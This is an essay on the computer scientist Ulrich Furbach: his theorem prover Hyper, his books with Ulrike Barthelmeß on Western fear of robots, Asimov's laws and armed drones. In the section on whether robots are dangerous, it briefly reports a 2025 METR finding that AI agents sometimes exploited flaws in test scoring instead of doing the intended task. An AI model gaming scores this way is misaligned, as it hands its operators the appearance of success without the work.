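# Ulrich Furbach on Asimov's laws, the fear of robots and machine ethics

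## Furbach's career, his field and his books with Ulrike Barthelmeß

Ulrich Furbach is a German computer scientist and a retired professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Koblenz. His field is automated reasoning, the branch of AI that builds programs to draw logical conclusions from stated premises. He also writes for readers outside computer science, mostly with Ulrike Barthelmeß, a humanities scholar. Together they have written about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and why people in the West so often fear robots. With the computer scientists Claudia Schon and Frieder Stolzenburg, he also used a program to check an ethical code for robots.

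Furbach took his diploma and his habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship) at the Technical University of Munich and his doctorate at the Bundeswehr University, according to his page at the University of Koblenz. The earliest entry under *Ulrich Furbach* in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, is a 1978 paper with Wolfgang Bibel and Joachim Schreiber on strategies for synthesizing algorithms. His 1983 doctoral thesis was on rules for transforming recursive function definitions. Judging by their titles, both works were about deriving programs by formal steps. He then moved to logic programming and later to theorem proving, and from 1987 to 1990 he headed the automated reasoning group at the Technical University of Munich.

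He then made his career in Koblenz, where he directed the Institute for Knowledge Media from 2000 to 2003. He has been president of CADE Inc., which organizes the main international conference on automated deduction, and speaker of the German AI society.

It is unclear exactly when Furbach retired. *Formierung eines Forschungsgebiets* (2018), a history of AI research in Munich, describes him and Bibel as retired professors, but a Universität Koblenz-Landau press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven* (2019), still calls him head of the university's AI group. He has continued to work. He is an adjunct professor at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India and co-owns wizAI, a company he co-founded. He led wizAI's part in a publicly funded project on automatic annotation for university dance teaching, which ran from 2021 to 2024. The newest publications in his dblp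 record date from 2024.

### Automated reasoning, Hyper and LogAnswer

If every dog is an animal and Rex is a dog, then Rex is an animal. Anyone can see this, but a program needs a procedure to show it, and most strong programs use refutation. The program adds the denial of the conclusion, "Rex is not an animal", to the two premises and looks for a contradiction. Because Rex is a dog, the first premise implies that he is an animal, which contradicts the denial. The three statements cannot all be true, so the conclusion holds whenever the premises do.

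A program that does this is a theorem prover. In *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*, Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020) describe its general task as determining whether a query Q is a logical consequence of a set of premises F. Q follows from F exactly when F together with not-Q is unsatisfiable, meaning that no interpretation makes all of it true at once.

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so if someone enters the premise that every dog is a plant, the prover will derive that Rex is a plant. Provers of this kind work in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, with words such as "every" and "some". Whether a query follows from the premises in first-order logic is only semi-decidable. If it follows, the prover will stop after a finite time and report it, but if it does not, the search may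 go on forever, so in practice somebody sets a time limit.

Furbach's best-known contribution is the hyper tableau calculus, a way of organizing this search that he published with Peter Baumgartner and Ilkka Niemelä in 1996. In 2007 he, Baumgartner and Björn Pelzer extended it to handle equality, meaning statements that two names stand for the same thing. The prover Hyper, which the Koblenz group used in nearly all its later work, implements this calculus.

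Hyper first rewrites the premises and the negated query as clauses, which can be read as if-then rules. It then builds a tree called a tableau. When a branch meets a rule's conditions, Hyper adds the rule's conclusion to that branch. If the conclusion offers alternatives ("this or that"), the branch forks. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. Once every branch has closed, the clauses cannot all be true, so the query is proved. A branch that stays open describes, at least in part, a situation in which the clauses hold.

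Barthelmeß and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The dog chewed on a bone". A translation program turns it into logic, with a dog *a*, a bone *b* and an act of chewing *c* in which *a* chews on *b*. Hyper adds general knowledge about dogs, eating and food. On one branch, the rules imply that *b* is a plant. Another clause rules out anything being both a bone and a plant, so that branch closes. The other branch stays open and contains the statements Hyper has collected: *a* is an animal and a carnivore, the chewing was a case of eating, and *b* is a dog treat.

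Strictly speaking, the prover failed here because it found no proof. But the open branch contains roughly what a person would take for granted on hearing the sentence. Barthelmeß and colleagues report that, across its applications, Hyper very rarely found a proof within the given limits. It usually ran out of time and returned a branch of this kind.

The most developed of those applications was LogAnswer, a system funded by the German Research Foundation that answered questions in German. A group at the distance-learning university in Hagen handled the language and supplied the knowledge base, while Furbach's group in Koblenz handled the deduction. In *Cognitive Systems and Question Answering*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) describe a store of 29.1 million sentences from a snapshot of the German Wikipedia, translated into logical form, plus 12,000 rules and facts of general background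 knowledge.

No prover can search all of that while a user waits, so LogAnswer first selected the most promising passages. It translated the question into logic and compared it with the Wikipedia text by criteria that were quick to compute, such as how many words a passage shared with the question and whether proper names turned up in it. A machine-learning algorithm ranked the passages on these features and passed up to 200 of them to Hyper. Taking one passage at a time, Hyper tried to prove the question from the passage and the background knowledge. A successful proof filled in the blank in the question, which gave the answer. A second ranking picked the three best proofs, and the user saw their answers highlighted in the original passages.

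When Hyper found no proof in time, the system relaxed the question. For example, if somebody asked which physicist, born in Ulm, won a Nobel Prize in 1921, and the passage contained the prize and the year but no birthplace, LogAnswer could drop the condition about Ulm and try again. Furbach and colleagues acknowledge that the system then finds an answer more often, but the answer is less likely to be relevant. They explain how LogAnswer worked but give no accuracy figures.

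The system shows that logic does little of such work alone. Hyper started only after a statistical ranking had discarded almost all of the text, and a further ranking then determined which of its proofs the user would see. In the follow-up project, RatioLog, the group tried to bring the machinery closer to human reasoning and took up deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The robot ethics work is based on this logic.

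### Asimov's three laws

The most famous ethical code for robots comes from Asimov's story "Runaround", which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

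The ranking of the laws largely determines what a robot must do. A robot ordered to strike someone must refuse, because the First Law outranks the Second. If it is ordered to walk into a furnace and nobody's safety is at stake, it must go, because obedience outranks self-preservation. The clause about inaction makes the First Law much more demanding than a ban on violence, since a robot that stands by while a child drowns has also broken it.

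Asimov had a literary reason for his laws, according to Barthelmess and Furbach (2014). Their essay *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, which they had presented at a conference the year before, traces this reason to an introduction he wrote in 1964. He disliked what he saw as the usual "Frankenstein" pattern, in which a man builds a robot and has to destroy it in the end. If the robot cannot harm people, the story no longer needs that ending. Asimov therefore wrote the laws to fix a stock plot, and he did not have to state them precisely enough for a machine to follow. Barthelmess and Furbach also ask whether real robots need the laws, and conclude that they do not.

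### The books

That essay grew out of *IRobot – uMan*, a 126-page German book whose subtitle translates roughly as "AI and culture: a relationship drama thousands of years old". Booksellers date the book to October 2011 and dblp to 2012. In it, Furbach and Barthelmess (2011) ask why people often find robots threatening and whether artificial systems can have emotions and consciousness. Their working thesis is that the history of literature and ideas can help readers look at current robotics without prejudice.

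They pair periods of culture with topics in AI, as the table of contents at the bookseller Lehmanns shows. Antiquity is paired with assistance systems, Romanticism with synthetic psychology and consciousness, and the twentieth century with industrialized war and robot war. Separate chapters deal with the golem, Frankenstein, Asimov's laws and the uncanny valley, Masahiro Mori's proposal that robots which look almost human cause unease. Technical sections near the end cover how robots see, hear and touch, as well as neural networks and genetic algorithms. The last chapter is about whether readers are afraid of being exposed as machines.

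The pairing for antiquity is an example. In the *Iliad*, the lame smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaids who can reason and speak, and who help him in his workshop. In their later essay, Barthelmess and Furbach treat the passage as a very early description of an assistance system like those drivers and pilots now rely on. The example works well as teaching because the reader meets a helpful robot before a dangerous one. It is weaker as evidence because Homer's handmaids serve a god, and a listener could enjoy them without deciding whether he would want one in his own house.

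The second book, *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven* ("AI from unfamiliar perspectives"), came out in 2019 and widens the subject from robots to the mind. Universität Koblenz-Landau announced it as a book for readers with no particular interest in technology and for scientists whom it might win over to the humanities. An English edition followed in 2023. The publisher had the text translated with the program DeepL, and a person then revised it, mainly for content.

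In the introduction to *A Different Look at Artificial Intelligence*, Barthelmeß and Furbach (2023) name their main guides: Marcel Proust, who wrote at length about memory; Vladimir Nabokov, who wrote about remembering and time; and the philosopher Henri Bergson, who wrote about how body, mind and consciousness are connected. In chapters on knowledge representation, mnemonics, free will, consciousness and language, they discuss such writers alongside AI techniques. They leave out science fiction, which was prominent in their first book. They say they were greatly tempted to include it, but did not want to discuss the possible consequences of possible developments in a distant future.

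The book's emblem is Proust's madeleine, the little cake whose taste brings back a whole episode of the narrator's past. LogAnswer could retrieve a fact only when someone asked it a question in roughly matching words, whereas the narrator's memory comes without a question and is far richer than the taste that triggers it. The comparison gives readers with no computer science background a fair idea of what a knowledge base lacks, and a later chapter is accordingly titled "Remembering: A Creative Act".

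Barthelmeß and Furbach address the question of what AI is through Alan Turing's 1950 essay rather than textbook definitions. Furbach had come across the essay in 1977 while looking for a dissertation topic. Turing began with a parlor game in which a man and a woman sit in one room and a questioner in another has to find out, in writing, which is which. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often as before. In the simpler version now called the Turing test, a machine and a human answer, and the questioner must pick out the human. Barthelmeß and Furbach point out that this ties intelligence very closely to verbal behavior.

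Barthelmeß studied German and Romance languages and literature in Munich and Toulouse, worked as a translator, taught German and French at grammar schools, and had a post in a research project on cognition at Koblenz, according to the author's note in Barthelmeß and Furbach. There is no record of how she and Furbach divide the writing, but given their different backgrounds, the readings of Proust and Homer presumably owe much to her, and the chapters on logic to him.

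Barthelmeß has also worked with Furbach on technical research. In their paper with Schon, they argue that Hyper, linked to a store of everyday knowledge with 1.6 million connections, can be regarded as a conscious system under two theories of consciousness. One of these, Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, likens the mind to a theater in which a spotlight picks out a few items while a vast body of knowledge stays in the dark. Hyper must also work on a small selection from a huge store, though its builders chose that design for practical reasons, without the theory in mind. The similarity is one of organization, and the philosopher John Searle, whose objections Barthelmeß and colleagues discuss, would deny that any amount of it produces experience.

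The third book, *Künstliche Intelligenz für Lehrkräfte* ("AI for teachers", 2024), is a collection that Furbach edited with Emanuel Kitzelmann, Tilman Michaeli and Ute Schmid. According to its subtitle, it introduces the subject and gives advice on teaching it. Furbach's own chapters, as dblp lists them, follow the two lines of his career. He writes with Christoph Benzmüller about drawing inferences from knowledge, and with Barthelmeß and Uwe Lorenz about how AI relates to other school subjects.

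## Why Western cultures fear robots, according to Barthelmeß and Furbach

Asimov wrote his laws for readers who expected robots to turn on people. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach argue that people imagined and built artificial beings for centuries without fearing them. They trace the Western fear of robots to a religious ban on acting like God and to the experience of industrialization, and they add that machines which look almost human cause unease. They compare the West with Japan, which in their view had neither the ban nor the same kind of industrialization.

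### Early robots that nobody feared

The oldest examples are Greek. They include Hephaestus's golden handmaids and Galatea, an ivory statue whose sculptor, Pygmalion, fell in love with her and prayed to Aphrodite until she came to life. The couple had a son and, in some versions, a daughter. Leonardo da Vinci designed a programmable vehicle, an android and a mechanical lion that moved and roared. By the Enlightenment, craftsmen were building automata that could write letters, draw or play music.

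The most famous machine of that period, the Mechanical Turk, was a fraud. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1770, and it seemed to play chess but had a person hidden inside. It toured Europe and North America and impressed Maria Theresa, Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Barthelmeß and Furbach say that more than 50 years passed before anyone exposed it. They conjecture that the Turk's admirers wanted to believe in it because people of the time had faith in reason and Leibniz had dreamed of settling disputes by calculation. They compare these admirers with the young man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", who falls in love with Olimpia and is too smitten to notice that she is an automaton.

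They conclude from these cases that nothing suggests the inventors feared their machines. That is probably true, but it is little evidence of how anyone else felt. "The Sandman" is also an odd choice for a history without fear. It is a horror story whose hero goes mad and falls to his death, and Freud made it the main example in his 1919 essay on the uncanny. A god gives life in both Greek stories, so they don't show how Greeks would have felt about a mortal who did the same.

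### Punishment for acting like God

Barthelmess and Furbach's main example of the darker tradition is the Golem. In the best-known version, the Jews of late 16th-century Prague live in a ghetto and suffer antisemitic attacks. Rabbi Löw, following a dream, shapes a clay figure and brings it to life with a ritual. The Golem protects the community well, but the rabbi has to deactivate it every Sabbath. One week he forgets, and in most tellings the Golem turns into a monster that someone has to destroy.

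Barthelmess and Furbach read this as a story about people who act like God by creating life and suffer for it. They find the same pattern in Genesis. The serpent promises Eve that she and Adam will be "like God" if they eat the fruit, and God punishes them when they do. When people build a tower to reach the sky, God confuses their language so that they cannot finish it. Greek tragedy has a similar idea in hubris, the arrogance toward the gods for which Prometheus and Niobe suffer. Barthelmess and Furbach hypothesize that science fiction took the pattern from Christian cultural history. They add that this hypothesis should hold for all Abrahamic religions, but they do not develop the claim.

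The pattern does appear in the Bible, but the Golem legend fits it less well. The legend is Jewish, yet Barthelmeß and Furbach first explain it by what "most Christian religions" forbid. In their version, creating the Golem causes no problems, and the trouble starts only when the rabbi forgets a routine shutdown. A reader could just as easily take this as a warning against carelessness.

Religion also cannot explain why the fear grew when it did. The ban on acting like God was already in force in Leonardo's Italy and Maria Theresa's Vienna, where, according to Barthelmeß and Furbach, nobody feared the automata. Religion may still have supplied the plot of the later robot stories.

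Barthelmeß and Furbach point out that in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, the creature becomes violent because people reject it. It asks Frankenstein for a companion, he refuses, and its loneliness leads it to kill. In many film versions, the creature is instead dangerous because something went wrong when Frankenstein made it. Barthelmeß and Furbach therefore suggest that what Asimov called the "Frankenstein" pattern should be called the "Golem" pattern.

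This is a fair reading of the novel, but it moves the blame from creating life to what the creator does afterwards. A kinder Frankenstein might have avoided the disaster, which makes little sense if the disaster was a punishment for creating life. Shelley also had hubris in mind, since she subtitled the book *The Modern Prometheus*. The essay does not settle how the two ideas fit together.

### The industrial revolution

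The second source fits the timing better. In the late 18th and 19th centuries, people left the countryside for fast-growing cities, working conditions got much worse, and machines came to dominate many workers' lives. Some English workers destroyed weaving machines, and Parliament made this a capital crime. The Luddites, the best known of the machine-breakers, fought the army, and some were executed after show trials. Barthelmeß and Furbach see a kind of technophobia in this, and a late echo of the period in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*.

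Historians have documented the machine-breaking thoroughly. The link to robots is harder to show, and Barthelmeß and Furbach say only that the experience "might be responsible" for negative feelings about them. A weaver who smashed a loom feared for his wages, which is different from a reader's fear that the robot in a story will kill its maker.

The obvious link between these fears is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labor. Barthelmess and Furbach mention the play in their introduction but do not use it here, and they misdate it to 1924. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008), which they cite, gives the correct year, 1921, and connects stories like *R.U.R.* with mixed feelings about industrialization and the social upheaval it caused. The essay has other errors, such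 as calling Asimov "Peter" and placing the serpent's words in the second chapter of Genesis instead of the third, but none of them affects the argument.

### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. His graph plots how familiar a robot feels against how human it looks. The curve rises at first, so a robot with a head and arms is more appealing than a factory machine. It drops sharply close to full human likeness and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The drop is deeper for robots that move.

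Barthelmeß and Furbach discuss two explanations for the drop. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by clinging to a shared view of the world. In experiments, people reminded of their mortality felt more drawn to those who shared their beliefs and less drawn to those who threatened those beliefs. An almost-human robot may remind us of death, and it does not belong to our group.

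The second explanation is that people dislike things that cross the boundary between categories. Leviticus forbids pork because the pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, so it fits neither class of animal. Zombies are neither fully alive nor fully dead. An android crosses the boundary between human and machine, and people dislike it more than the other cases because humans are one of the two categories.

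The uncanny valley effect itself now has good support. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) cites a 2022 meta-analysis of 247 effects that found a large effect overall, and says that large studies have reproduced the shape of Mori's curve. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, participants rated how likable, friendly and relaxed robots, androids and human faces seemed, and their ratings showed the predicted dip.

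The explanations have held up less well. According to MacDorman, the evidence favors perceptual theories, in which mismatched features, such as a human face with mechanical movements, give conflicting signals about what the thing is. People find a humanlike robot about as eerie after 50 milliseconds as after three seconds. That leaves little time for conscious thoughts of death, although a reminder of death could also work unconsciously. The category explanation is closer to the perceptual theories, but those theories do not require a cultural rule about which things belong together.

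Even if the evidence for the uncanny valley were solid, it would not explain why the West in particular fears robots. Mori was Japanese, and the idea existed in Japan long before him. MacDorman translates an interview with the playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724), who tells of a court lady in love with a man she could not meet. She had a wooden statue made of him, exact down to the pores and the number of teeth. When she came near it, she found it "vacant and eerie", lost her passion for the man as well, and soon threw the statue out.

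Finding a machine eerie is also very different from expecting it to attack, and it may not even put people off a machine they have to use. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a study of AI doctors with different avatars, people who found the humanlike doctor eerier rated its competence and presence only slightly lower, and neither link was statistically significant.

### Mazlish's discontinuities and the contrast with Japan

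Barthelmess and Furbach also draw on the historian Bruce Mazlish, who identified four "discontinuities", beliefs that set Western people apart from the rest of nature: that the earth is the center of the universe, that God created humankind as Genesis describes, that the mind is rational, and that mind and mechanism are separate. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud overturned the first three, and each loss hurt people's sense of who they were. Intelligent machines now threaten the fourth. Japan has no such history of injury because it never held these beliefs. MacDorman and colleagues note that Buddhist and neo-Confucian thought has no single act of creation and no sharp line between mind and matter.

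This idea is elegant but very hard to test. It assumes that ordinary people felt Copernicus's theory as a blow and that the feeling somehow carried over to robots centuries later. One could equally expect a culture that had survived three such blows to take the fourth calmly.

Japanese popular culture does treat robots differently. Its most famous comic-book robot, Astro Boy, is a hero. In 2007 the Foreign Ministry made him its envoy for safe overseas travel, and one city lists him as a registered citizen. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built a copy of himself that can stand in for him at meetings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes Japanese pictures in which a person and a robot look at the same object together, whereas Western images tend to be more confrontational.

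Barthelmess and Furbach leave out Astro Boy's origins, which fit their reading of *Frankenstein* rather well. MacDorman and colleagues recount that his maker builds him to replace a son and then rejects him. But a second mentor takes him on, and he grows up to fight crime.

Barthelmeß and Furbach explain the difference between Japanese and Western attitudes to robots partly by religion. Traditional Shinto holds that everything, including lifeless objects, has a spiritual essence, and it does not forbid acting like God. In 1928 the Japanese robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura described artificial humans as the grandchildren of nature. Barthelmeß and Furbach also argue that Japan industrialized late, mostly after the Second World War, and that living standards rose as it did, so people had no reason to smash machines.

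The dates are questionable, since Japan began modernizing under the Meiji emperor in the 19th century. MacDorman and colleagues offer a simpler economic explanation, that Japanese companies introducing robots usually retrained their workers, while American ones more often dismissed theirs. They also report that Japanese researchers commonly cited Shinto animism to explain the country's acceptance of robots, but that none admitted to believing in it.

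Barthelmess and Furbach hedge nearly all of these links with "might" or "our hypothesis". In their final section, however, they state without hedging that the fear stems from cultural history and religious traditions, and that robots are no real threat.

### Do the Japanese fear robots less?

MacDorman and colleagues mention Mazlish, Shinto, Nishimura's remark and the rule about pork in their introduction, then test the contrast with Japan. They emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Participants filled in a questionnaire and did two implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort pictures and words. In one test, participants press one key for robots and weapons and another for humans and harmless objects, and later the pairing changes. People who are faster when robots and weapons share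 a key associate the two more closely.

About 95% of the Japanese participants were men, against 52% of the Americans, so the fairest comparison is between men.

| Measure (men only) | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| Index of experiences with robots | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Prefers robots (+3) or people (−3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feels warm (+5) or cold (−5) toward robots | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Finds robots safe (+5) or threatening (−5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
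| Finds robots (+3) or people (−3) more threatening | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Implicit test: pleasant words go with robots (+) or humans (−) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit test: weapons go with robots (+) or humans (−) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Barthelmess and Furbach overstate the case when they write that it was "not possible to prove any differences" in this research. Every row except the one on pleasant words shows a small but statistically significant difference, and most of the differences fit their theory. Both groups preferred people to robots, and their answers differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. One result goes against the theory, since the Americans were more inclined than the Japanese to call people a bigger threat than robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that violent crime in the US may be the reason. They found the similarities more striking than the differences and saw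 no good evidence that Japan is a robot-loving society.

Barthelmess and Furbach suggest that professors may be too highly educated to show the difference. That is possible, and MacDorman and colleagues also warn that the two faculties may not represent their countries. But the essay cites no other measurements, so its evidence for the contrast is Astro Boy and a few similar examples.

Scholars still explain attitudes to machines in much the same way. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* attributes the contrast between Asia and the West to history, religion and how much contact people have had with the technology. Newer data are mixed. For *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022), Diana, Kawahara and colleagues tested 669 Dutch and Japanese people. The Japanese were more positive about robots on the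 questionnaire, but the implicit tests showed no difference.

In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of a cleaning robot and asked them to imagine meeting it in public. On seven-point scales, the Japanese reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and felt more emotionally threatened (3.19 against 2.38). The Germans were slightly more willing to have such robots in their city (5.74 against 5.44). Fear was low in both countries, and a boxy cleaning machine has little in common with the Golem. Still, if the essay were right about everyday attitudes, the Germans should have been more afraid.

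Survey answers about AI do not split neatly by religion either. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report the share of adults in 25 countries who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 50% in the US, but only 29% in Germany and 28% in Japan. Turkey (26%) and Israel (21%) were both below Japan, although Barthelmeß and Furbach expect the ban on acting like God to have an effect in all Abrahamic religions. However, worry about AI in daily life is broader than fear of robots and may have more to do with jobs or privacy.

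The best evidence for a real cultural difference concerns how people treat machines. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play games for money against a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In one game, the first player could take a safe 30 points for each side or trust the second player, who could then split the gains at 70 points each or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Across the games, Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. The Japanese participants treated both alike. This fits the idea that Japanese culture distinguishes less sharply between people and things, but it is weak evidence about fear, since the Americans were taking advantage of the machine.

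The religious explanation has some direct support too. *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023) reports a survey of 3,781 people in the US and Japan about moral care for robots, which was higher in Japan. Greater religiosity was associated with less moral care in the US and more in Japan, but specific values explained the pattern better. Americans who put humans at the center cared less about robots, while Japanese people with animist beliefs cared more. These findings are close to what Barthelmess and Furbach would predict, but they are correlations, and someone can deny a robot moral concern without fearing it.

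## Whether robots are dangerous: Asimov's laws, armed drones and superintelligence

Barthelmess and Furbach answer the question in their title, *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, twice. Their first answer is no. Their second, which concerns military robots, is much closer to yes. The reasoning behind the first goes roughly like this:

1. Asimov's laws are an attempt to protect people from robots.
2. Western people fear robots because of their cultural history and religious traditions.
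3. There is in fact "no real menace by robots".
4. Engineers can make a machine safe through its ordinary functions, without giving it moral rules.
5. So nobody needs to teach robots the laws.

Cars are the main example for the fourth step. When Barthelmess and Furbach were writing, cars could already keep to their lane, brake for obstacles and steer into parking spaces, and Nevada was licensing self-driving ones. Engineers added these functions to prevent accidents, so they protect people much as the First Law demands, but nobody had proposed programming the law into a car. The other example is the modern airliner, in which computers do much of the flying.

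### Where the first answer is weak

The second step, that the fear of robots has a cultural origin, does not support the third, that robots are harmless. A man may fear floods because his grandmother read him the story of Noah, and he may also live on a flood plain. To find out whether he is right to worry, one has to look at the river. Barthelmess and Furbach put both claims into a single sentence, almost as if one followed from the other. Since it doesn't, the claim that robots are harmless depends on the examples of the cars and the aircraft.

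The car example correctly shows that an automatic brake can save a pedestrian without any concept of a human being. But it does not meet the First Law's clause on inaction, since a car that brakes for pedestrians will still drive past an injured cyclist. Engineers also fit such brakes because a car is more dangerous without them, so the example shows that engineers can reduce a danger, not that there is none.

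Aircraft turned out to be a weaker example. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Asimov's laws would not have helped, because the software had no way to detect that it was endangering anyone. This suggests that the laws may be useless even where machines are dangerous, which is a better argument for the essay's conclusion than the one it gives.

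German law has since moved somewhat closer to Asimov's laws. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with the protection of human life as the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

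So legislators did want a ranking with human life at the top, which counts against the suggestion that safe functions make such rules unnecessary. But the section is a technical requirement for manufacturers. It contains no duty to obey like the Second Law's and no general duty to rescue like the First Law's, and the car does not have to understand it.

Three months before the section took effect, Barthelmeß and Furbach (2021) wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?* that nobody could yet formulate ethical norms so that an AI system could apply them in complex and varied situations. Their example was the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway train by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. They cited a German government commission, which said in 2017 that technical systems must be designed to avoid accidents but could not be standardized to replace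 the judgment of a responsible driver. The law is consistent with this limit, since it does not specify whether a car may sacrifice one person to save five.

More recent evidence comes from software rather than robots. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents had sometimes exploited flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task their operators intended.

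This limits how far Barthelmess and Furbach's reasoning extends, without refuting what they said about the robots of 2013, which did narrow jobs that engineers had defined in advance. Engineers can build safety into a lane assistant because they know what it will do, but they know much less about what a general-purpose agent will do while pursuing its goal.

### Armed drones and the case for a ban

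The second answer starts from machines that people build to harm others. Barthelmess and Furbach point to the drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The state sending the drones was not formally at war with these countries, and the strikes killed and injured a significant number of civilians. Barthelmess and Furbach believe the world would not have accepted the same attacks so readily from manned aircraft. They also ask whether a third country may legally help, for example by supplying reconnaissance data or hosting the drones' pilots.

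They propose a ban on building or using robots that violate the First Law. Their model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits making and using chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks. They admit that the ban would be very hard to police, because anyone can easily arm a harmless drone.

The two answers are more compatible than they first appear. In the usual story, a robot turns on the person who made it, whereas an armed drone does what its operators want. If the danger comes from the operators, it makes sense to put the rule in a treaty instead of in the robot. But then "no real menace by robots" can only mean that robots will not rebel, because armed drones still endanger the people they fly over.

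The First Law is also a poor basis for a treaty. It is about what a robot does of its own accord, but the drones used in Pakistan had human pilots, as the essay mentions, so a ban on robots that choose to harm people would not have covered those strikes. A ban on every unmanned machine that harms people would cover them, but it would also cover cruise missiles, and few military powers would sign it. Banning only weapons that select their own targets has more support, but it would not have covered those strikes either.

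The essay had asked whether such strikes were legal, but in 2021 Barthelmeß and Furbach wrote that targeted killings in countries where the use of armed forces is not possible clearly violate international law. The US government has disputed this view by appealing to self-defense. They also noted that the American drone war depended on a satellite station at the Ramstein air base in Germany. The best argument for military robots is that sending machines into battle spares soldiers. Barthelmeß and Furbach replied that states are much readier to enter a conflict when their own people are not directly involved in the fighting. That is plausible, but they cite no study of it in either text.

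As a model, the Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual use better than their worry suggests. It defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so it allows chlorine for treating water but bans it in shells, and inspectors visit chemical plants. Autonomy is the greater difficulty, because the same armed drone can fire on a pilot's command or select its own target, depending on software that its owner can change after an inspection.

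Barthelmeß and Furbach give an example of how hard this is to see from outside. In 2020 the US Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane with an AI system as co-pilot. The system controlled the sensors and tactical navigation, but it was unclear exactly how it and the human pilot divided the work.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. An expert group had a mandate to work out elements of an instrument by the convention's review conference in November 2026, but the mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a binding treaty.

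### The limits of AI, then and now

A drone doesn't need much intelligence to carry out a strike. But fears of an AI escaping human control depend on what AI can do, and in 2021 Barthelmeß and Furbach saw considerable limits to its abilities.

They explain a neural network through pictures of cats. An encoder turns each picture into numbers, the network multiplies and adds them, and whenever the answer is wrong, a training procedure slightly changes the weights. After thousands of rounds, the network recognizes most cats. A person would point to the fur and whiskers, but the network has only handled numbers, so nobody can expect it to explain its answer. This lack of explanation matters when AI systems sort job applications or help doctors.

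Logic has the opposite problem. A theorem prover can show that Socrates is mortal because he is human, but it fails on everyday knowledge. One test question asks whether the cause of "My body casts a shadow on the grass" was that the sun had risen or that someone had cut the grass. To answer it, a prover has to find the few relevant facts about light in an enormous knowledge base. Barthelmeß and Furbach acknowledge that statistical methods already did much better on such questions, though these methods didn't give reasons for their answers.

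The question comes from a collection called Choice of Plausible Alternatives, and by 2022 the best language models were answering about 99 percent of its questions correctly. Models now also generate reasons in ordinary language. This only partly addresses the objection, because those reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Barthelmeß and Furbach also warn that a system learns only what is in its training data, so a text generator such as GPT-3 will pick up prejudices against women or Muslims. The warning about bias still holds, but the claim no longer holds as a limit on ability, since AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no training text contained the proofs.

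Furbach (2024), in *On Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and Consciousness*, starts from the Wason selection task, in which people have to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. When the rule is about vowels and even numbers, fewer than 25% get it right. When the rule is that nobody under 21 may drink beer, about 75% do, although the logic is the same. Furbach concludes that people reason with the meaning of words as well as their form. He therefore uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, to choose which background facts to give a prover.

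Drawing on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, Furbach adds that commonsense reasoning requires meaning, connections to the world and "some form of consciousness". This is hard to maintain now that language models pass tests of common sense, because either they have some form of consciousness or a machine can pass the tests without any. Furbach could reply that the models pass without really reasoning, but then a lack of consciousness no longer limits what machines can do. He mentions ChatGPT only in passing and does not discuss this problem.

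### Could Hyper be conscious?

Furbach's own candidate for a conscious machine is Hyper. Barthelmeß and colleagues base their argument for it on Baars's theater of the mind and Giulio Tononi's information integration theory.

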